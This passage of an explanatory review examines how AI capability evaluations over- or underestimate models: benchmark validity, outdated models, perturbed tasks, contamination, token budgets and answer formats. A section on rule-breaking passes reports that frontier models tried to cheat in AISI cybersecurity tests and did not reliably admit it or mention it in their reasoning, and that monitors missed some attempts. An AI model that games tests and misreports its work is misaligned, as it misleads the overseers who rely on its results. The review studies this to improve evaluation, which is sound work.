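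The survey also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it gave equal weight to tests that hardly anyone uses and tests that every developer reports. The equal weighting could matter a lot, since a study of 3,765 benchmarks, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found that only a small minority became widely used.

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the ability and measure it without mixing in others, such as following a strict answer format. They should choose representative questions, explain the limits of any data they reuse, and check for contamination. They should also compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and argue for the benchmark's validity.

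Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K. Its creators wrote new questions and reported variation between runs, but they didn't analyse errors or keep a secret set of questions, and contamination has probably raised scores since. Bean and colleagues still consider the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, and have doubts only when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. So a missing safeguard weakens the published case for a claim without making the claim false. The survey can show how often benchmarks lack safeguards, but finding out whether a particular score is misleading requires examining that benchmark more closely.

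### Conclusions about "AI" from weaker models

Most critics of benchmarks worry that high scores make models look better than they are. Underestimating models has had less attention, although *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) urged caution in reporting how language systems fail. For example, a researcher may conclude that AI can't do a task after seeing a cheap or outdated model fail at it.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, looked for the conditions that make this error likely. They searched a large index of academic papers and found 112,303 candidates published between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers reporting tests of a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

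Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind the tested models were using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The scale sets GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model it tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over most of the period, so the median gap is roughly ten months of progress.

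This figure depends on when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor could search the full text of 4,757 papers for a test date, and they found one in only 18.4%. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If testing took place earlier than this, there were fewer good models to choose from and the gap was smaller. With an assumed delay of a year, the median falls to 3.83 points, and with no delay it rises to 14.84.

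Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and whose model had an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. One explanation is that 180 days is too short because most studies take closer to a year to appear. Another is that researchers who record their test dates also tend to choose better models. These papers are not a random sample, since 28% of the medical papers gave a date but only 5% of the coding papers did. The data can't separate the two explanations, so it is safer to say that the typical paper tested a model somewhat behind the best than to rely on either number.

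A smaller uncertainty comes from papers that identify the model only as "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor treated these models as GPT-3.5. When they instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01.

They also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class rather than about the models tested. A language model labelled the abstracts, and they corrected the estimate for its errors using 231 papers that two people had also labelled. The two people sometimes disagreed, and using only one person's labels would have given 50.2% or 58.6%. Readers usually can't tell from an abstract exactly what was tested. For example, whether reasoning mode is on can determine whether GPT-5 appears able to multiply, but only 23 of 1,044 abstracts about models with such a mode specified the setting.

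Negative general conclusions mislead more than positive ones. An old model's success is enough to show that AI can interpret a scan, but its failure is poor evidence that no available system can. The 52.5% includes both positive and negative conclusions, and some may rest on tests of many strong models, so it isn't an estimate of how many papers underrate AI.

Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions tested models that were further behind the frontier. If weak models were causing much of the pessimism, the gap should be larger in those papers. In their main analysis it was 0.29 points smaller, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger, so they found no sign of this pattern. Outdated models could still have produced some of the negative conclusions, because the papers also differed in how hard their tasks were. Only repeating a study with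 a better model would show whether its conclusion changes, and they left that to others.

### Why the evidence is out of date

Other surveys support the finding that evaluations lag behind the technology, using the age of the models instead of a capability score. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Of the 2026 publications whose newest model had a known successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Slow peer review explains only part of this lag, because for about 81% of the journal articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. Gabashvili warns that a newer release doesn't invalidate a finding or prove that the new model would do better on the same task.

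In medicine, the most rigorous studies test some of the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the typical randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the typical preprint. The time that trials take doesn't explain this gap well, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies, though there were only 22 such trials. The larger difference was that 62% of trials tested a family that its developer no longer updated. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model during the trial.

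Half of the trials also gave too little detail to identify which version of the model they had tested. If one of these trials found that AI didn't help doctors, nobody could rerun it on the same version to learn whether the model lacked the ability or the researchers had failed to elicit it.

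## Experiments that change the task, and what they show about success

Experimenters have changed tasks, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, to find out whether a high score came from the capability or from a shortcut. If it came from the capability, the model should still do well as long as the new items require that capability. A model that relies on the shortcut should do worse than chance on items where the shortcut gives a wrong answer.

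### Items on which the shortcut fails

An early example concerns textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For instance, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered by checking whether every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. This check gives the right answer here, but it gives the same answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

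McCoy and colleagues had reason to suspect the shortcut because, in a standard training set for the task, 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. A model that learned it would be right on 89% of those examples. To test this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, they generated 30,000 new sentence pairs, with the shortcut wrong on half of them. They used only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the training set, so unfamiliar grammar was an unlikely cause of failure.

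Four models, including BERT, which was then state of the art, had scored well on the standard test. On the new pairs, they were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because a model that couldn't handle the sentences would be wrong about half the time. To be wrong nine times in ten, it must be using a rule that reliably gives the wrong answer on these pairs.

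The result is weaker evidence that the models had learned no grammar. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Yet an earlier study had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subject from object. Adding examples like the new ones to the training set also improved the models' scores. McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data, which had rarely required the models to use what they had learned about word order.

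### The same problem with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, looked for a less specific shortcut, which was to match a question to similar ones from training and copy the steps. They turned 100 of the school word problems in GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. In a separate test they added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are the results, in percent, for four of their 25 models:

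| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised from these drops that current models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. Researchers still cite the work this way. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (November 2026), a paper on training methods, takes the lower scores on the new versions as a sign that models had partly memorised GSM8K.

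The drop in the third column is weak evidence for either conclusion. The scores of o1-preview on the 50 new sets had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If the original 100 questions are just one more set of the same kind, a gap of 3.3 points or more would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues got much stronger results because their test treated the original score as exact. They acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. The fact that most models' scores dropped is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be a little easier than their new versions, every model's score would tend to drop.

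The original questions seem to have been easier. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions contained larger numbers. They reran 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and only eight showed a significant change. For four of those, the change was no longer significant after correcting for the size of the numbers.

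They then varied the format of the answers to find out why the eight models did worse. Phi-2's drop vanished when it could write code instead of doing the arithmetic itself, so it probably struggled with calculation. Gemma-2b did better when it listed the given quantities before solving, which suggests that it was losing track of them. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. They could easily have missed a small drop with 100 templates, so a non-significant drop may still be real. They also tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and left out the questions with irrelevant remarks.

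Those questions produced much larger drops. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The drops, 15 points for o1-preview and more than 60 for Phi-3-mini, are too large to be due to chance.

But school problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a pupil might also look for a use for the small kiwis. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and o1-preview left out the donated items. This mistake looks more like a misreading of the question than an inability to reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They showed two models eight solved problems in which the right solution ignored the extra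 remark. Llama3-8B did no better afterwards, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. They also argued that a child who really understood the mathematics wouldn't be confused by a change of names, but they gave no results from children. Giving the same questions to a school class would show how much of the drop in accuracy is peculiar to models.

The effect has been much weaker in later tests. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) made seven kinds of graded change to the same 100 problems. When the text contained irrelevant material, performance collapsed only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

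*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) tested newer models on harder problems. It disguised problems from the AIME mathematics exam in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, and explained to the models how to undo the change. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about half for two of the open models. Some of the loss clearly came from difficulty reading the text rather than from the mathematics. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text wound back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it wound up and down the columns.

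Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 52%, about as much as the scores of the weakest open models. However, its replies showed that it had refused most of the prompts with scrambled characters, possibly because its safety filters classified them as attacks. Golikov and colleagues therefore didn't count the drop as a failure of reasoning, though it would have looked like one from the scores alone.

### Altered rules

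A model that has learned the general pattern of a school problem can cope with new numbers, so a stricter test changes the rules as well. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks, which they called counterfactual. The tasks included sums in base 9, programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 35 is 63, but a model that recites ordinary addition would answer 62. Sums that need no carry in base 9 have the same answer in both systems (21 + 34 is 55), so they can't be used to check whether a model is following the new rules or reciting.

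Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time. Scores were consistently and often substantially lower under the altered rules, but still better than chance on most tasks. They also checked that the models understood each new rule by asking a simple question about it, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed this check and still did worse on the task itself. The check is a useful control because a model that doesn't understand base 9 might fail to add in it for that reason alone.

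It is harder to rule out that the altered tasks were simply more difficult. Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty, and that base 11, for instance, requires an extra digit. But all the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. If difficulty were the whole explanation, base 16 should have been among the worst, because it needs six extra digits and is further from ordinary arithmetic. Familiarity explains the order better. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap for the unusual bases but didn't close it.

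Wu and colleagues accept that people might also do worse on altered tasks when they have little time, but suspect that people would manage with enough time, citing Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. This is plausible for base 9, but the researchers didn't test anyone. The same allowance should apply to models, and those of 2023 had far less room to reason before answering than current ones.

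A drop also doesn't mean that the ability is absent. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters answered 74.8% of ordinary questions correctly and 41.2% of questions whose rules contradicted what it had learned. The paper concludes that models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge" when they meet such rules. But reciting should have produced wrong answers on the altered questions, and the model still got two in five of them right. If the two sets were equally hard and luck played little part, more than half of its original success didn't depend on recitation. A smaller model's score fell similarly, from 64.2% to 36.0%. Neither model applies new rules reliably, but both can sometimes apply them. Wu and colleagues likewise treat reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum, partly because the models that did best on the ordinary tasks also tended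 to do best on the altered ones.

Most disputes about these experiments are over which of a few explanations accounts for a drop in performance when the task changes, and each explanation can be tested with a control condition.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The altered items are harder | Give both versions to people, or to models that can't have seen the originals | They do worse on the altered version too |
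| The model didn't understand the new rule | Ask a much simpler question about the rule | The model gets that wrong too |
| The model recited the old answer | Compare its wrong answers with those that the old rule gives | They match |
| The model didn't attempt the task | Read its replies | They contain refusals or break off early |

Comparing the wrong answers takes little effort and is probably the most neglected of these. A model that answers 62 to the base 9 sum has almost certainly used base 10, while one that answers 64 has probably tried to use base 9 and made a mistake.

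### Defining a concept and using it

A tester can also keep the original question and add a second one that anyone who really knew the first answer should get right. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models to define a concept and then use it. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

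Mancoridis and colleagues begin by arguing why exams work for people. There are countless possible ways to misunderstand haikus, but people misunderstand them in only a few. Someone who thinks that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions for which the correct interpretation is the only human one that gives all the right answers. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but has an incorrect interpretation of the concept.

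They conclude that a test designed for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. This goes a little beyond what they prove, which is that the test is valid if people and models have the same set of possible interpretations. A test only needs to be one that a model can't pass while misunderstanding the concept. Models could misunderstand haikus in ways that no person ever has, and a longer or better exam might still detect every misunderstanding. But nobody knows which misunderstandings models are prone to, so an exam's success with people is little evidence of its guess rate for models. This undermines the common practice of giving a model a law or medical exam and drawing the conclusion one would draw about a student.

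Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of requests to produce an example of it and 40% of requests to edit one. When asked to recognise examples, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means pure guessing.

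People also recite definitions that they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that one might want to see a student use the quadratic formula before crediting them with understanding it. So they required some correct uses as well as the definition, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. The extra requirement only modestly raised the share of concepts understood. However, ten in a row is a strict criterion, since someone who is right 95% of the time would get all ten right on only 60% of attempts.

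The paper answers the objection that people might fail the same tasks with examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples are persuasive, but they can't show how often people make other errors. A better control would be to give the same tasks to people who can define the concepts correctly. If those people recognised 95% of the examples of each concept, the models' 72.5% would show that a correct definition is weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person, but if they recognised 75%, the models would have failed about as often as people do.

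The framework also assigns each model one fixed interpretation, so it doesn't allow for slips. A second experiment suggests that this is unrealistic. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, classify it as one or the other. A model with a stable but mistaken interpretation of the concept would still give consistent answers. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about a third of the time, while those of o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, were inconsistent in fewer than 2% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues take such inconsistencies as a sign of incoherent concepts, but frequent slips in producing or classifying the examples would give the same results.

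### Instructions for invented languages

The experiments described so far mostly use failure on a new task to cast doubt on success on an old one. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* instead uses success on a new task as evidence. It describes the rules of invented languages to models without giving sample output, and chooses rules that go against the patterns of ordinary text. A model that follows these rules can't be relying on familiar word patterns alone.

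The simplest task includes a control for the possibility that a model just repeats what is in the prompt. One prompt asks for an ordinary story. Another lists letter pairs that are rare in English but still asks for an ordinary story. A third presents the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in it. In GPT-4o's typical story for each prompt, the rare pairs made up 0%, 0.2% and 57% of all letter pairs, respectively. Mentioning the pairs therefore had almost no effect on GPT-4o's stories unless the prompt also told it to use them. Llama, the only model in the study not further trained to follow instructions, used the pairs about as little when told to as when they were only mentioned.

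Using listed letters on request is a modest achievement, and the translation tasks are more demanding. In one, the ending *-qw* marks the past in the first language and the future in the second, and two other endings also change their meanings, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. A correct translation has to satisfy about fifteen such constraints. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did, but an untranslated copy of the original sentence might do so too, and would have been a better control. The exact matches are more convincing, because Qwen with its reasoning mode on sometimes produced the whole translation correctly, which is very unlikely to happen by luck.

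In the hardest task, the prompt and the correct answer had no characters in common. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen's median similarity to the answer fell to 0.65, GPT-4o's was 0.06, and two models scored 0. The paper concludes that some models can form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction, but that their output still depends heavily on familiar forms. It does not claim that they understand as people do. One clear success is enough to show that some models can form these abstractions, so the many failures don't contradict the conclusion.

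The paper uses the same reasoning to question existing benchmarks. In ordinary text, the meaningful answer is usually also the statistically likely one, so we can't tell from a high score whether a model was following meaning or statistical likelihood.

### Checking for contamination

An invented language is a useful test only if the model didn't see it in training. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, lets a model succeed on the test without being able to do the task elsewhere. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* reports a search of eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the study's prompts and answers. Only one string appeared, at most four times in any collection and always in an unrelated context.

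A search of the training data is most convincing for models like OLMo, whose training data is public. For GPT-4o, the search is indirect because OpenAI hasn't published the data. Even when the data is public, a search for exact strings can miss a paraphrase or a translation.

Testing models on material newer than their training data avoids this problem. Some of the poems in the potemkin study came from competitions held after the training cutoff of every tested model, so the models can't have memorised which techniques those poems use. This safeguard is strong but temporary, because once the poems and their labels are online, the next generation of models may train on them.

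Changing the numbers in a problem, as GSM-Symbolic does, makes a memorised answer wrong but may also make the problem harder. Golikov and colleagues instead disguised the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and kept the original answers, so a model could in principle undo the disguise, recognise the problem and recall the answer. GPT-5.4's drop of only 3% therefore shows that it can cope with strange formatting, but not that it worked out the solutions. A test that combined the disguise with new numbers would check for both recalled answers and difficulty with strange formatting.

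### Passes that broke the rules

In agent tests, a model can also pass by using a method that the rules forbid. Changing the items may not help, because the same method may work on every version. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an analysis of such behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs, and the rate of attempts didn't consistently rise or fall with capability.

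The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) says the analysis covered five models, with 475 runs of each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. That would be about 67 runs. If all of them had ended in unquestioned passes where the model would otherwise have failed, its score would have been 14 percentage points too high. The true rate may be higher, because AISI used an automated monitor to find the attempts and warns that it probably missed some.

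Asking a model what it did is not a reliable check. The models didn't consistently admit to their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts, the full records of a model's actions, before it publishes a capability result. It states that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Reading transcripts is slow, and it doesn't always make a test's results usable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation.

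Testers also have to decide how to score runs in which they catch the model breaking the rules. Suppose that in 100 runs a model passes 60 within the rules, passes 15 by breaking them, and fails 25. Its score is 75% if nobody reads the transcripts and 60% if the testers count the rule-breaking runs as failures. If they leave those runs out, as Harding and Sharadin's protocol would suggest for outputs that aren't attempts at the task, it is 71%. Counting them as failures is right for a buyer who needs an agent that keeps to the rules. It may be too harsh as a measure of what the model can do, because a model that took a forbidden route might also have managed the permitted one. Testers could find out by running the same tasks again with the forbidden route closed.

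## Experiments that change the test conditions, and what they show about failure

To find out why a model failed, experimenters keep the model and the task the same and remove an obstacle that isn't part of the capability. GPT-5, for example, multiplied badly until experimenters let it reason for longer. If a model still fails after the change, they have ruled out one explanation.

Removing obstacles makes a model less likely to fail at tasks it can do, so any remaining failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. The change must not alter the capability being tested, though. Giving a model a calculator would improve its multiplication, but it wouldn't show whether the model can multiply unaided.

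### Larger token budgets

A small token budget is an obstacle that testers can easily remove. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran five benchmarks on six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2025 and March 2026. They added results that AISI, where they work, had already collected on two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

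Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million in the cybersecurity tests. The researchers estimated that this was roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. Whenever the text in a run passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model had written. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if it gave nearly the same answer three times in a row. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the software told the model whether each answer was right. In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

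The table shows how many percentage points the average score rose between the usual budget and the largest one tested. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, averaged over both conditions.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
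| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's. Its total gain was small because its budget grew by only about a third, as some published tests already allow a lot of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, starts from 1 million tokens and reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% by 10 million. So how much capability a standard test misses depends heavily on which budget counts as standard. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since it is based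 on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. They counted a score as level if it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. On TerminalBench all six models were still improving, as were all ten models on a set of 71 short cybersecurity tasks. On FrontierMath the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than the newer ones. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off, but none did so within the usual 64,000 tokens.

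If a curve is still rising, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. A level curve is harder to interpret. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, the curves levelled off for both the oldest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the 32 steps.

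On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The questions may depend on medical knowledge that no amount of reasoning can supply. But GPT-4o-mini, the small model that graded the replies, may have failed to give better answers higher scores, or the scaffold may have been a poor fit for the task. McFadyen and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and they don't conclude that more computation is useless in medicine. Resubmitting answers did help. The share of runs scoring above the overall median was 14.2 percentage points higher for each run's best answer than for its first. However, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who read only the last answer would benefit less.

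### Why newer models gain more

Newer models tended to benefit more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. On all six benchmarks with more than one task, newer models had more tasks within reach, and on all but HealthBench they solved those tasks more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six, so their progress came mostly from solving harder tasks and doing so more often.

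Harder tasks usually need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and new models differ most from old ones on those tasks.

A model's token budget can change estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on short cybersecurity tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

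The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit for its main trend because it keeps old and new models comparable, and because the newest models solve almost everything without it. A low limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, but it doesn't show the most a model can do.

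### What feedback changes

Telling a model whether its answer is right removes an obstacle, and it also gives the model information: if the answer is wrong, the model can keep searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Without feedback, 98% of runs on this benchmark ended because the model was repeating itself.

With feedback, the test measures whether a model can find an answer that something else can recognise as correct. A programmer with a set of automatic checks can provide this feedback, and so can a mathematician with software that verifies proofs. Someone who asks an expert question because they don't know the answer has no such check, so the result without feedback is a better guide for them.

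Repeated submissions also raise the guess rate, with or without feedback, because one right answer is enough. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing right each time and its guesses are independent, it has a 49% chance of getting at least one right in 13 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

They also rescored the runs without feedback using only the first or only the last answer. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models reached right answers and kept them. A success after many submissions therefore shows that a model can produce the right answer, but not that it can identify which of its answers is right.

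### The Cooling Tower test

When a task has several stages, a model may fail before it reaches the stage that matters. AISI built a simulated attack called Cooling Tower to test how well models can attack operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In April 2026, it ran this test on an early checkpoint (a saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model couldn't complete the test with 100 million tokens. But it got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary office IT, so AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show any weakness against industrial systems. The chance of completing the whole test is

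P(complete) = P(pass the IT sections) × P(complete the rest, having passed them).

If the first factor is close to zero, the model will fail whether the second is 0.01 or 0.99. The failure was good evidence about the model's skill with that IT network but almost no evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Concluding from the April result that Mythos Preview couldn't attack industrial systems would therefore have been wrong about the later version. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the success supports a claim only about poorly defended systems.

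The model changed between the tests, so the later success doesn't prove that the early checkpoint could already handle industrial systems. AISI could have tested this by starting the early checkpoint where the IT sections end, much as *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* gave models the correct results for the earlier steps of a task. A failure from that point would have been evidence that the checkpoint couldn't handle industrial systems.

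### Demands that are not part of the ability

Psychologists use the term "task demands" for what a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. A child may fail a reasoning test because they didn't understand the question or couldn't remember all of it. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

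One way to test a model's grammar is to show it "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" and ask which is more correct. Another is to measure which sentence the model assigns a higher probability, which doesn't require it to interpret a question about grammar. Hu and Frank also compared asking with measuring probability when the task was to predict the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared the answers that models wrote freely with the answers from a list to which the models assigned the highest probability.

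The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap was usually larger for smaller models. This relation was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. The exception was a set of trick questions on which larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training, and the less demanding method revealed its abilities earlier. A study that finds an ability only in models above a certain size may therefore have found the size at which models can handle the question format.

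Hu and Frank distinguish making a test easier from making it purer. Using smaller numbers makes an arithmetic test easier, whereas removing the story around a sum removes a task demand. A single change can do both. Multiple choice spares the model from writing an answer, but it also raises the chance of guessing correctly. It can even be more demanding than writing an answer if the wrong options are very tempting.

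### Probabilities can hide a shortcut too

When researchers read a model's probabilities, the model doesn't need to follow instructions, but it may still use shortcuts. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) uses this method for the false-belief test, which psychologists developed for children. In each story, one person puts an object somewhere and another person moves it. The first person should expect the object in its new place if they saw the move, and in its old place if they didn't.

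Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 open models 192 versions of 12 stories and compared the probabilities of the two places. In half of the versions the last sentence began like "Alex thinks the book is in the", and in the other half like "Alex goes to get the book from the". These are the shares of correct answers for two sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of its basic training, before anyone trained it to follow instructions:

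| Model size and wording | Alex didn't see the move | Alex saw the move | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, "goes to get" | 54% | 90% | 72% |
| 13 billion parameters, "thinks" | 94% | 19% | 56% |
| 32 billion parameters, "goes to get" | 83% | 75% | 79% |
| 32 billion parameters, "thinks" | 98% | 35% | 67% |

The word "thinks" made both models more likely to choose the old place, whether or not that was right. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people often use the word when a belief may be false, and that models learn this association from their training text. The stories in which Alex saw the move show that "thinks" was supplying a shortcut. A tester who used only the false-belief stories would have scored the smaller model at 94% with "thinks" and 54% with "goes", and might easily have concluded that "goes" imposed an unfair task demand and that "thinks" only made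 the question clearer.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues would credit a model with understanding beliefs only if it did equally well on both kinds of story. But they don't conclude that the models have no such understanding, since a strong association could interfere with a real ability.

### Answer formats

The required answer format can also make a model seem to lack an ability. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models from three companies to reason in Greek and compared them with the originals. On commonsense questions, all 12 retrained versions they checked scored 3.0 points lower, which looked as if the training had made them forget something. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and wanted only a letter in reply, the retrained versions scored 1.7 points higher than the originals.

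A gain of 1.7 points is only five questions out of 300, so it doesn't show that the training improved common sense, but it does undermine the claim that the models had forgotten anything. Single-letter answers aren't always the better format. On logic problems, they reduced an original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, perhaps because the model had no room to work through the steps.

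Scoring rules can also make a model seem less capable than it is. In 70% of its replies, one retrained version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS left out the final answer line that the prompt required. It scored 74.6% on mathematics overall, but 92.2% on the replies that included the line. Part of this gap may exist because the model included the line more often on easy questions. On another model's replies, the scoring software marked five right answers wrong because it read 17.500, which is 17,500 in Greek notation, as 17.5.

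### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

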